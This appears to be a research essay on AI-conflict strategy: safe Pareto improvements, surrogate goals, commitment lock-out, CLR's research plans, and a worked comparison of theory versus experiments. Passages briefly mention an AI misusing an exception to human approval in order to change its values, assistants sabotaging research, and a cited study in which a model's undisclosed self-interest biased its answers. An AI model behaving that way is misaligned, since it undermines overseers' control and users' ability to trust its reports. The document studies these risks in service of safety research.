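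DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents whose programs can read each other's source code, and give conditions under which these worries don't stop the agents. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get nothing. If each assistant expects the other to yield, both can insist on their favorite slot and miss the meeting.

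In their solution, each program announces a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, given certain beliefs, an agent loses nothing by accepting fallbacks that guarantee each side at least its worst efficient payoff. An outcome is efficient if no other would help one party without hurting another. In the meeting example, the worst efficient payoff is 1 for each principal, so both get at least 1 instead of 0.

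This guarantee can be weak. If two AIs can divide a resource worth 100 however they like, each one's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing while the other takes everything. If a clash would only waste the resource, the AIs gain nothing from the guarantee. But if each would also lose 60 in the clash, both avoid that loss. So the guarantee matters most for very destructive conflicts. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that renegotiation guarantees nothing more.

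According to DiGiovanni's agenda, theorists need to relax or better understand three assumptions behind the result: that the agents commit simultaneously, that they hold certain beliefs about counterparts that opt out, and that they can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances.

Whether commitments are simultaneous depends mainly on the situation, such as how fast news of a commitment travels. An AI's design matters too, because some AIs may be able to bind themselves sooner than others. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the core argument doesn't need the assumption of simultaneous commitment, but that this needs more careful checking.

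Whether the assumption about beliefs holds depends more on how developers build the AI. Roughly, an agent must believe that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. It has some reason to believe this, because if A withholds the fallback from anyone who bargains harder against agents like A, then B would lose the fallback by doing so. However, B might react to a crude signal, such as whether A uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and what an AI reacts to depends partly on its training. DiGiovanni also reports a flaw in the published algorithm, which offers the fallback unconditionally and so leaves the agent open to exploitation. A fix looks straightforward, but theorists haven't yet confirmed that it works.

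Verifying counterfactual behavior depends most on how the AI works. In the doomsday example, A needs to know that B would have demanded 80% whether or not A took part. A can check this by reading B's code if B is a short program, but a neural network's behavior depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what it would demand. Developers could write the renegotiation rule in ordinary code around the network, but the network would still produce the original demand.

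Surrogate goals might be easier to verify, because a counterpart might only need to confirm that the AI's goals had changed. DiGiovanni leaves this question open. But training a language model to care about the sphere could also change how readily it gives in to threats, given that Hunter and colleagues measured side effects when they strengthened single traits.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach also assumes that agents play games with the same structure in the same way, once theorists remove the actions that are always worse than some alternative. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption explicitly, and the agreement in the Chicken table relies on it. Language models may not satisfy it, since the model in Ali's experiment chose differently when it was given counts it could have worked out itself. A model this sensitive to presentation might write "dare" more readily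 than it would actually dare.

### Kovarik's objection

The definition compares *f*(*p*) with *p* while keeping *p* fixed. DiGiovanni cites Vojtech Kovarik's objection that this is unrealistic, because agents that know about safe Pareto improvements may choose different strategies in the first place, much as insured drivers may take more risks.

The earlier example of two AIs that can lock in a 60% demand shows how much damage this could do. Suppose both AIs know that a safe Pareto improvement will replace any clash, worth 0 to each, with a milder contest worth 30 to each. Each AI then does better by locking in if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do so. Without the improvement, that threshold is 20%. If each AI thinks the other is 30% likely to lock in, both will lock in and receive 30, whereas they would have stayed flexible and received 50 each if neither had known about the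 improvement.

This can happen without anyone planning it. A company whose negotiating AIs rarely suffer from clashes may gradually come to favor the more aggressive AIs.

One reply is to restrict how agents choose their demands, and DiGiovanni describes two possible restrictions. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part. This isn't enough in the example above. Neither AI there reacts to the other's choice, so both satisfy it and still end up worse off.

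Foreknowledge independence is stricter. It requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part. The two AIs would then have to stay flexible, because each would have stayed flexible without the milder contest. DiGiovanni thinks the argument for requiring this is less clear, and describes both definitions as provisional.

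Another reply is that the order of events matters. An AI that gets its surrogate goal before setting its demands has reason to be careful, because it cares about threats to that goal. Someone who sets the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will come later, has less reason to be careful. Oesterheld worries that people could make this mistake over many years, for instance by making riskier decisions now because they expect to hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal later. Developers would have to keep to the right order in practice, and no theorem can ensure that they will.

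Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification for the original framework. A safe Pareto improvement may be better for everyone than the default instructions to the representatives, but the players could have chosen some third set of instructions. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by requiring an improvement on any programs the agents might have used, not just on one default. That makes the comparison fairer, but agents who expect the improvement could still choose more aggressive programs as a result.

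### Bargaining without equilibrium

Critics often complain that bargaining theory describes only perfect agents. The complaint is strongest against theories that assume a Nash equilibrium, because agents can't count on reaching one unless they predict each other correctly. DiGiovanni considers dropping the equilibrium assumption one of the most important starting points for a good theory of AI bargaining.

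DiGiovanni (2026) argues that AIs may have good reasons not to learn what they would need to know to reach equilibrium. Suppose Bob can look at Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. Looking would help him avoid a clash, but Alice can program her AI to demand more from anyone who looks, because someone who looks first is probably willing to adjust. Bob may then prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict. Making a demand he could later revoke would leave him open to the same treatment.

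DiGiovanni argues that capable AIs may not be able to predict each other from past behavior, because the past cases may have had lower stakes and the AIs may have changed their reasoning since. Rational agents can predict each other by asking what they would do themselves only if they think alike, and there may be several reasonable ways to think about a bargaining problem.

The 60% example shows the difference the assumption makes. It has three equilibria. In two, one AI locks in and the other stays flexible. In the third, each locks in with probability 20%, so they clash 4% of the time. DiGiovanni would ask what each AI is likely to believe about the other, and why. With the 10% estimates from the earlier calculation, both lock in, so they clash every time.

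This theory allows for agents that are badly mistaken about each other, so the complaint about perfect agents doesn't apply to much of it. The agents are still idealized in other ways. DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. Dropping the equilibrium assumption makes the theory more realistic, but also somewhat less independent of the paradigm. A theorist can calculate an equilibrium from the payoffs alone, but an AI's beliefs about its rivals depend partly on how it was trained.

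### What a new paradigm would mean for theory

If transformative AI won't be a language model, experiments on language models will probably be worth less. We can conclude that theory will be worth more only if we also expect the new kind of agent to meet the theory's assumptions. If it doesn't, both methods lose value, and theory could lose more than experiments.

Whether the premise holds depends on which new paradigm replaces language models. An AI with an explicit goal and short, readable code would fit the theory better than today's models, because other agents could check how it would behave. An opaque system that keeps learning after its release might fit worse, because later learning could undo a commitment that others had already verified.

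Supporters of theory can argue that highly capable agents of any design will tend to notice and avoid obvious losses. This makes them more likely to weigh the consequences of their strategies, as the theory assumes, but it doesn't make the agents easy to verify. Transparency wouldn't solve everything either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that it could make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones.

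Theory may also be useful without a new paradigm. DiGiovanni and colleagues call their framework idealized, but suggest its insights could apply to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. A language-model agent could sign such a contract, and its counterpart could read the terms without understanding the agent's neural network. This might provide some of the verification the theory needs, although the contract wouldn't show whether the agent had raised its demands because it expected a fallback.

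Some of the theory's practical advice applies to almost any design. DiGiovanni imagines developers who prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could prevent this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, which DiGiovanni thinks would add very little risk of misalignment. That may be too optimistic, because an AI that wanted to change its values could misuse the exception. Whatever kind of AI they are building, the developers have to decide before such a war whether to include the exception.

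## The case for dividing the effort

A researcher who isn't sure when transformative AI will arrive, or what kind of system it will be, can divide their effort between theory and experiments on language models. The simplest argument for doing so is that the experiments should be useful if transformative AI descends from language models, and theory might be useful if it doesn't. Another is that the methods depend on each other, since theorists can work out which behavior would be a mistake and experimenters can find out whether any real AI behaves that way.

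These arguments call for different projects. Insurance works even if the theorists and experimenters never talk to each other, and it works best when their projects would fail for different reasons. But if the two methods are supposed to guide each other, both groups have to work on the same question. The Center on Long-Term Risk now does some of each, and its plans and reviews from 2020 to 2026 describe how that mix developed.

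### Changes of method, 2020 to 2026

In the 2020 agenda, Clifton expected transformative AI to have a quite different architecture from the systems of the time, but proposed experiments on existing systems anyway, for two reasons. Parts of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) might survive into transformative AI, in which case the results could apply directly. Even if they didn't, the experiments could lay the groundwork for studying cooperation failures in more advanced systems.

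Many of the experiments Clifton had in mind used agents that learn games by trial and error, not language models. In one proposed setup, two agents agree on a joint plan, and each switches to a punishment policy if it detects the other cheating. In theory, punishing the cheater as harshly as possible from then on can keep both agents honest if each can see what the other does. Clifton still thought this policy looked very dangerous, and noted that it does badly in studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even rare errors can end cooperation. If each agent has a 1% chance per round of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, the chance that both are still cooperating after 100 rounds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

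Clifton suggested training agents to punish more forgivingly, and asked how cooperation deteriorates as agents can observe less of each other's behavior. We could probably learn little about language-model agents from measurements of the game-playing agents of 2020. But someone who had run the experiment would know to test language-model agents with imperfect information about each other, and to check what they do after wrongly concluding that another agent has defected.

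Some of Clifton's proposed experiments didn't depend much on AI architecture, because they were about how people behave. Humans may supervise powerful AIs or act on their advice during a crisis, so it's useful to know when people will believe an AI's commitments. Clifton cited a war game in which Quek (2017) found that people went to war much more often when nobody could enforce commitments.

By February 2025 the group had decided to put most of its research effort into experiments with language models. Taylor and Cook (2025) explained in *2025 Plans* that many promising ways to reduce s-risks go through AI companies, AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. The group wanted to work with these people and to be known by the end of the year as a leader in one relevant area of research. Experiments would build useful skills, create openings for collaboration, and be "externally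 legible", meaning roughly that outsiders could understand and judge the work.

Taylor and Cook did not give short timelines or paradigm continuity as a reason for the change. Someone who expects transformative AI in the 2040s could accept all of their reasons, provided the skills and relationships last until then. Someone who expects a new paradigm could accept most of them, since a company that trusts the group might also take its advice about a different kind of system. But the reasons depend on today's leading companies still mattering when transformative AI arrives, which is more likely if it arrives soon.

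Taylor and Cook also planned some "nearcasting", which usually means working through strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. That comes close to assuming both a short timeline and continuity. But the nearcasting was part of a separate project on when and how to intervene, and they didn't use it to justify the experiments.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considered three topics for its main agenda. The first was personas. The second was how models behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations, where they might draw each other far from the situations their safety training covered. The third was how to get AI assistants to contribute to research on strategy and other non-empirical questions. The group planned to choose based on tractability, fit with the team, and opportunities for outside collaboration. It chose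 personas, although the work on interactions would have been more directly about conflict.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives the reasons for the two streams that came out of this. The Center studied personas because a malicious persona would be an especially worrying failure from an s-risk perspective, and because personas are a useful way to think about how training generalizes. It studied safe Pareto improvements because they could limit the damage from AI conflict. Timelines and the paradigm aren't among these reasons either. The persona researchers' bet on continuity, described earlier, was only about which experiments to run.

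Staff changes may have mattered as much as forecasts. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Taylor, who had become research director, left in August. Warncke then led the empirical research. In a group this small, losing one person can change which projects are possible, and the group had named team fit as a criterion.

Trying to give AI companies practical advice also showed that the group needed more theory as well as more experiments. In 2025 the group drafted policies that companies could adopt to make transformative AI more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, and it planned to turn them into finished, practical requests in 2026. It discussed the proposals at a workshop in February 2026. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, people from outside the group stressed that it needed to clear up more of the underlying concepts and to test models for unambiguously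 bad behavior. DiGiovanni's agenda, published in April, includes both.

### Tests that depend on theory

DiGiovanni divides the agenda into three workstreams. One tests current models, another develops the theory and uses it in a pitch to AI companies, and the third prepares for AI systems to take over some of the research.

The tests look for ways in which a model might close off a safe Pareto improvement or fail to see one. The table lists the main ones, with illustrations based on the earlier problem in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. (The illustrations are not DiGiovanni's own test questions.)

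| Failure | How it might look in the 60% problem |
| --- | --- |
| Endorsing a harmful commitment | The model advises its user to bind the successor to 60%, with no exceptions |
| Not suggesting a safe Pareto improvement | The model discusses only how much to demand, although both sides could agree to honor a simulated contest |
| Misunderstanding the concept | The model calls a 50–50 split a safe Pareto improvement, although an AI that would have won 60% loses by it |
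| Reasoning badly about incentives | The model rejects every fallback because it thinks that offering one means demanding less |
| Overconfidence | The model treats a question that experts dispute, such as whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, as settled |
| Not investigating | The model has time and a search tool, but commits without looking for alternatives |

Without the theory, a tester could easily count every lock-in as a mistake, even though the earlier calculation showed that locking in 60% can be a sensible gamble. Failing to look for alternatives is much harder to defend when the model had a clear reason to look and enough time and tools to do it.

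DiGiovanni wants to start with simple examples and make them steadily more realistic, moving from the chats and delegated negotiations described earlier to richer simulated environments. One is *Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players also gain by looking after their own populations. DiGiovanni also wants to test whether a simple remedy works, such as giving the model material about safe Pareto improvements before it answers.

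The group would then share the results with safety teams at AI companies and help them design a response. The response could backfire, because a model that has learned to avoid hasty commitments might also delay a commitment that would have made a safe Pareto improvement possible. Hunter and colleagues found that training models to cooperate also made them more punitive, which suggests that this worry is realistic. It is one reason DiGiovanni concentrates on narrow errors rather than broad bargaining style.

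Unambiguous failures may also be rare. DiGiovanni thinks they could plausibly appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. If a model fails in 1% of them, testers need about 300 independent tries to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, so a developer would learn very little from a handful of reassuring conversations. A rare failure could still matter, because a single irreversible commitment could be enough to cause harm.

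By the summer of 2026 the group had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models were willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a guide for people who want to join this work. It covers how to run the tests, what to try next and what should count as unambiguously bad. DiGiovanni keeps the project in a private repository and invites collaborators to ask for access, so outsiders can't yet easily repeat the work. The April agenda used a preliminary example to make the case for testing, but didn't estimate how often models fail.

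So far, tests have influenced theory less than theory has influenced tests. DiGiovanni mainly wants to use test results to improve models and persuade companies. If the tests turn out to be less informative than hoped, the group will put more effort into theory and research automation. Tests could also inform theory. For example, an experimenter could vary only whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements, the crude signal mentioned earlier, and see whether a model's demands change. The result might not hold for transformative AI, but it would show theorists whether the crude signal is only a theoretical possibility.

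DiGiovanni plans to combine the two kinds of work in the pitch to AI companies. Its readers would be technical staff who make decisions about training and deployment and who may never have studied game theory. It would show them mistakes by leading models and explain how current practices could accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements. It would also discuss historical precedents, such as single combat, where two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior won honor by touching an enemy without killing him. DiGiovanni would ask companies only to keep safe Pareto improvements possible where doing so would be a small burden. An engineer who sees their own company's model make a foolish commitment may be easier to convince than one who has read only a proof, so showing such mistakes could shorten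 the theory's lead time.

### Why some theory may be urgent

If transformative AI is only a few years away, theory may come too late, and very capable AIs could later do it better than people. DiGiovanni partly agrees. Transformative AIs will probably be better placed than humans to carry out safe Pareto improvements because they can make stronger commitments, and DiGiovanni expects they will probably do so without help.

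The argument for starting now is that someone might rule out the option before those AIs exist. DiGiovanni describes two ways this could happen. In implementation lock-out, an early decision leaves later AIs unable to use a safe Pareto improvement. The ban on changing an AI's values without human approval, described earlier, would do this if no humans were left to approve a surrogate goal. In incentive lock-out, the AIs can still use one, but some no longer have a good reason to agree to it. This could happen if an AI adopts its surrogate goal only after fixing its demands, since a counterpart may then suspect that the demands are reckless.

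These dangers don't all point to the same advice. A developer who worries about hasty commitments might tell an AI to commit to nothing for now. But it may be harder to give agents a reason to use safe Pareto improvements once one of them has committed. If so, an AI that waits could lose the opportunity when another agent commits first. Surrogate goals could also work without the doubtful assumptions about beliefs and verification that the renegotiation results rely on, and getting their timing right would then become a priority. Theorists haven't settled these questions, and a developer can't settle them by watching current models negotiate.

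This argument depends more on the order of events than on their dates. If transformative AI comes soon, the early commitments will too, so a short timeline makes this part of the theory more urgent, though not all of it. A better account of how two AIs should divide a resource can wait until AIs can help with it, provided that nobody has ruled out its use in the meantime. The argument still fails if the timeline is too short for theorists to reach an answer and persuade a developer to act on it before the commitments happen.

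The argument also depends on the early decisions being hard to reverse. A company can usually change a rule in the next version of its model. It is much harder to undo a commitment that other parties have verified and rely on, or one that a successor inherits after its makers have lost control. Nobody has shown how many early decisions would be this hard to reverse. DiGiovanni plans to collect possible lock-out scenarios and, ideally, turn them into a checklist of simple warning signs that AIs and people could consult before committing.

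DiGiovanni names two findings that would count against a checklist. One is that most of the danger comes from races to commit first, which are hard to stop. The other is that most of it comes from mistakes that AIs and people would avoid if they knew about safe Pareto improvements, in which case putting good material about the idea into training data might achieve most of what a checklist could. Either finding would also weaken the case for spending years on the finer points of the theory, though the training material would still need to include some theory.

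The argument depends largely on the stakes. DiGiovanni thinks it is likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that AIs will use safe Pareto improvements by default, and that the conflicts these improvements could prevent are bad enough to justify making their use more likely. This is a reason to do some work on lock-out, but it doesn't settle how much, because persona researchers can also point to enormous stakes.

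*CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published in November, keeps the same reasoning and adds that both kinds of lock-out become more dangerous if leading AI companies pay little attention to safe Pareto improvements, or if AIs aren't especially good at reasoning about them. Tests can measure how well AIs reason about these improvements, so they remain useful even to someone who cares mainly about the theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still collecting expert advice on the 2027 plans and says it wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed.

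Other theoretical questions can wait for AI assistants. One is how an AI's views on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) would affect its willingness to use safe Pareto improvements. In April 2026 DiGiovanni reported that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject but helped with some tasks, and that the number of such tasks might soon grow quickly. The group is building a benchmark to learn which tasks it can hand over to models, such as finding errors in theoretical claims. But people often can't check conceptual work quickly.

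### Whether a small group can do both

The obvious objection is that a small group may do neither job well if it divides its effort. Theorists and experimenters need different skills, and each project needs someone experienced to supervise it. The Center on Long-Term Risk says progress on safe Pareto improvements is "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity on this agenda".

The division is also very uneven. Of the eight fellows who joined the group in June 2026, six worked on personas, one on broader strategy, and one on safe Pareto improvements with a mentor from outside the group. In another program, the persona researchers supervised 15 people on three projects. For 2026, the group planned to hire one to three empirical researchers and one conceptual researcher, who would join the project on when and how to intervene. By the summer, it planned to hire for safe Pareto improvements too.

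To find more people and see who might be worth hiring, the group announced a four-week online course for August, taking five to seven hours a week. The last week splits into a conceptual and an empirical stream. The course may be the right way to fix a shortage of researchers, but DiGiovanni, who leads the agenda and has the least time to spare, was also due to hold its office hours.

Moving people from personas to safe Pareto improvements wouldn't necessarily help, because someone who is good at fine-tuning models may not be good at game theory. Work in one stream also does little to test ideas from the other. Persona research has moved toward AIs that would create suffering deliberately, and a result about emergent misalignment doesn't show whether a model would make a foolish commitment in a negotiation. This separation is fine if the goal is insurance, and may even be an advantage. But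 theory and experiment on conflict work closely together mostly inside the smaller stream, which has very few people to cover tests, theory and research automation.

A group also doesn't have to prepare for every possible future if other groups are covering some of them. The specialists whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated multi-agent evaluations highly, and many people outside the Center on Long-Term Risk can run experiments on language models, but far fewer know the theory of safe Pareto improvements. The group might therefore do more good by working out which commitments are dangerous, writing a few clear tests, and letting a larger team run them. This would only work if another team were willing to run the tests. A team that has never heard of safe Pareto improvements probably won't do so without some convincing examples, which the group would have to produce itself.

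## How the two beliefs change the value of each method

The case for experiments and the case for theory suggest, as a simple rule, that short timelines and continuity favor experiments, while long timelines and discontinuity favor theory. A small calculation shows what this rule assumes. Its numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and readers can substitute their own.

Transformative AI may come soon or late, and it may or may not develop from language-model agents, which makes four possible worlds. In each world, a method's value is *f* × *a*, where *f* is the chance that its results are ready in time and someone adopts them, and *a* is the share of those results that apply to the systems that arrive. This assumes that a year of work with either method produces equally important results, provided they are ready in time and apply to those systems.

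| World | Experiments (*f* × *a*) | Theory (*f* × *a*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soon, with descent | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| Soon, without descent | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| Late, with descent | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Late, without descent | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |

Experiments get a high *f* because developers can use some results almost immediately, as with inoculation prompting. Theory gets a low *f* in the soon worlds because theorists have worked on safe Pareto improvements since 2016 and are still preparing their pitch to AI companies. Experiments get a lower *a* in the late worlds because systems change a lot over time, even within one paradigm. Keeping theory's *a* at 0.4 everywhere is a simplification, since some new kinds of AI would fit the theory's assumptions better than others.

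Suppose there is a 90% chance of descent if transformative AI comes soon and a 50% chance if it comes late. Experiments are then worth 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.368 if it comes soon, and 0.5 × 0.225 + 0.5 × 0.045 = 0.135 if it comes late. If *p* is the chance of "soon", experiments are the better choice when

0.368*p* + 0.135(1 − *p*) > 0.08*p* + 0.28(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above about 33.5%. A researcher can therefore think that late arrival is considerably more likely and still prefer experiments, because experiments win by 0.288 in the soon worlds and lose by only 0.145 in the late ones.

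With these numbers, timing matters more than descent. Theory does better in both late worlds, and experiments do at least as well as theory in both soon worlds. Descent affects how much is at stake, which moves the break-even point. If the chance of descent in the late worlds were 90% instead of 50%, experiments would be the better choice once *p* exceeded about 20%. If the chance of descent in the soon worlds were only 50%, *p* would have to exceed about 48%. Theory's lead in the late world with descent is narrow enough that raising the *a* for experiments there from 0.25 to 0.32 would reverse it.

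### How much of the theory applies

With theory's *a* cut from 0.4 to 0.1 and everything else unchanged, theory is worth 0.02 if transformative AI comes soon and 0.07 if it comes late, compared with 0.368 and 0.135 for experiments. Experiments therefore have the higher expected value whatever the chance of "soon". Theory is still worth more in the late world without descent, by 0.07 to 0.045, but that world would need to make up more than 86% of the late cases for theory to have the higher expected value across them.

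So a third belief, about how closely advanced AIs will resemble idealized bargainers, can outweigh the other two. Experiments are more valuable at every *p* once theory's *a* falls below about 0.19. Even if every theoretical result applied, experiments would be more valuable for any *p* above 77%. Two researchers could agree about timelines and the paradigm and still choose different methods because one puts theory's *a* at 0.4 and the other at 0.1.

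Theorists at the Center on Long-Term Risk doubt that agents will play an equilibrium, which is a reason to give a low *a* to older results that assume they will. Giving each theoretical result its own *a* would be more accurate. For example, a proof about agents that can read each other's code might get 0.1, while a warning about the order in which to make commitments might get much more.

### Leverage

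The calculation weights each world only by its probability, but it should also account for leverage, which is how much good a piece of work can be expected to do if a given timeline is right. People often say short timelines have more leverage, because fewer people are preparing for them and the danger is greater. If so, researchers should give short timelines more weight than their probability alone justifies.

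Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this. It compares scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and separates two ways of improving the future:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in the chance that AI takes over, multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.
- Trajectory impact is the increase in the value of a future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

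Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if the future is likely to go badly anyway, but people who argue for short timelines usually consider only how much they could reduce the risk of takeover. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the chance of a near-best future if AI doesn't take over. Each multiplied together the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or of trade between groups with different values. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 for the same years.

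By these estimates, the 2035 future is worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much as the 2027 one, and the 2045 future is worth 0.67 or 0.98 times as much as the 2027 one. The main problem in 2027 is that a few people might seize power during a very fast transition. By 2045, the main problem is the greater influence of authoritarian governments, particularly China's.

These ratios can serve as weights for the late worlds. With the 2035 ratios, the *p* at which experiments become the better choice rises from 33.5% to 39% or 44%. With the 2045 ratios, it falls to 25% or 33%. (The first researcher's published factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, which would change the 25% to 27%.) These shifts are smaller than the one from changing theory's *a* from 0.4 to 0.1. Forethought warns that the researchers might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day, and considers the general point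 more important than the numbers.

The ratios don't fit conflict research very well, either. They measure the chance of a near-best future, but researchers who worry about s-risks want to know how much suffering they could prevent, and Forethought has no estimate of that.

It is also unclear which kind of impact conflict research has. Forethought lists threats among the things that could stop groups with different values from trading, which suggests that preventing threats has trajectory impact. Forethought tentatively recommends focusing that kind of work on long timelines, because AI is less likely to take over in them. But misaligned AIs could also fight or threaten one another after a takeover. Work that prevents this keeps its value if AI takes over, so this reason for favoring long timelines applies only partly.

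Leverage also depends on what a person has to offer. For reducing takeover risk, Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start now probably have the most leverage on short timelines, since there would be little time to train anyone else. Funders probably have more leverage on timelines of around 2035, because new projects need time before they can spend large amounts well, and because there would be more researchers to fund. The effective altruism community, from which much of this work comes, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight years of such growth would make it two to six times as large.

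Safety researchers could lose influence in the meantime. Forethought points out that they have close ties to today's leading AI companies and would probably have less access to a government project or a Chinese developer. That would reduce *f* for both methods in the late worlds. If it halved *f* there, experiments would be more valuable than theory once *p* exceeded about 20%, because theory gets most of its value from those worlds.

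### Working now or later

Someone who expects transformative AI to come late can also postpone some of the work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers when to do different kinds of work on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what would help. A person who spends ten years on one part of AI safety may learn later that another part mattered more, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway.

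Ord gives four reasons to do some work early:

- Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction. A correction is worth more if it comes sooner.
- Self-improvement, such as training, pays off for longer if a person does it early.
- Growth means using work or money now to get more of both later. Ord suggests that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.
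- Serial depth is the number of steps that people have to take one after another. A long chain of research needs an early start, however many people eventually join.

Ord thought it plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. The size of these effects depends on his 2014 forecast, which put most AI risk 25 to 35 years away.

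This fits poorly with the simple rule. If transformative AI is decades away, Ord's reasoning favors training people, gathering resources and deciding what to work on over spending those decades on bargaining theory. Most of the specific research would wait until later. A detailed theory of safe Pareto improvements is specific research, and it could turn out to address the wrong danger, or AIs could develop it without help.

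The best reason to start theory early is probably its serial depth, meaning that some results have to wait for earlier ones. For example, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's fast method for finding agreements could hardly have come before Oesterheld and Conitzer's definitions. But some of the slow progress may come from a shortage of theorists rather than from this dependence on earlier results. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about the other factors, and noted that examples from business usually involve a couple of years at most.

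Ord returned to the subject in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, and was more favorable to slow projects. A book takes about five years to have a substantial effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or doing foundational research. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

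In the four-world calculation, a 20% chance of "soon" gives theory an overall *f* of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6. Missing the deadline is then a moderate rather than decisive drawback. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) summarizes an interview in which Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value this way, which is easily worth accepting if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good. But few people can expect such a large advantage. Ord also points out that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favors direct work today and sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late.

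### Cases in which the rule reverses

Some theory is more valuable if transformative AI comes soon. If an early decision could permanently rule out safe Pareto improvements, theorists have to identify it before anyone makes it. When transformative AI comes soon, experiments are worth 0.368 and theory 0.08, so a theoretical result would have to matter 4.6 times as much as a typical experimental one to be worth the same. A result that prevents an irreversible mistake might matter that much, and it might also be easier to adopt if it amounts to a short warning about what not to commit to. If that raised *f* to 0.5, the result would need to matter only 1.8 times as much.

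DiGiovanni mentions that even if nobody rules out safe Pareto improvements, AIs might not adopt them before the first serious conflicts, which is a further reason for urgency. The agenda emphasizes this less because asking companies to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to prioritize it. All urgent theory has to be ready before the first dangerous commitment, which may come well before transformative AI, so the *f* for this work could also be lower than 0.2.

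AI assistants could also weaken the rule. If they raised theory's *f* in the soon worlds from 0.2 to 0.6, experiments would be the better choice only if *p* were above 53%. DiGiovanni expects this to be slowed by a lack of specialized data, context and infrastructure, and by the difficulty of checking conceptual work. One planned remedy is to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle mistakes. DiGiovanni isn't very worried about misaligned assistants sabotaging the research, because safe Pareto improvements are supposed to benefit everyone, including the assistants.

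An assistant could still distort the work without meaning to sabotage it. In *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found that models' own values influence their answers to questions that are hard to check. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to pop when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI. It mostly didn't disclose this influence. A theorist who asks a model whether an AI should give up some bargaining power has reason to worry about a similar bias. This experiment on current models therefore helps people do theory, whether or not its results apply to transformative AI.

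Experiments can also be the better choice on long timelines, because they can build a field. In the late worlds, a year of experiments is worth 0.135 and a year of theory is worth 0.28, but the 0.135 includes only the value of the experiments' results. Suppose that doing experiments also attracts and trains people who later do work worth 0.28 a year. Ten years of experiments would then be worth as much as ten years of theory if they led to about five extra years of such work. Theory surely attracts some people too, so experiments would have to lead to about five more years of such work than theory does.

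That seems like a modest requirement. Ord makes a similar exception for early research that gives a field academic credibility or helps it raise money and recruit. Forethought notes that people who prepare for short timelines form a community that can do other work if AI takes longer. But most of this benefit disappears if the extra people are unwilling to change subject and keep fine-tuning language models after the field has moved on.

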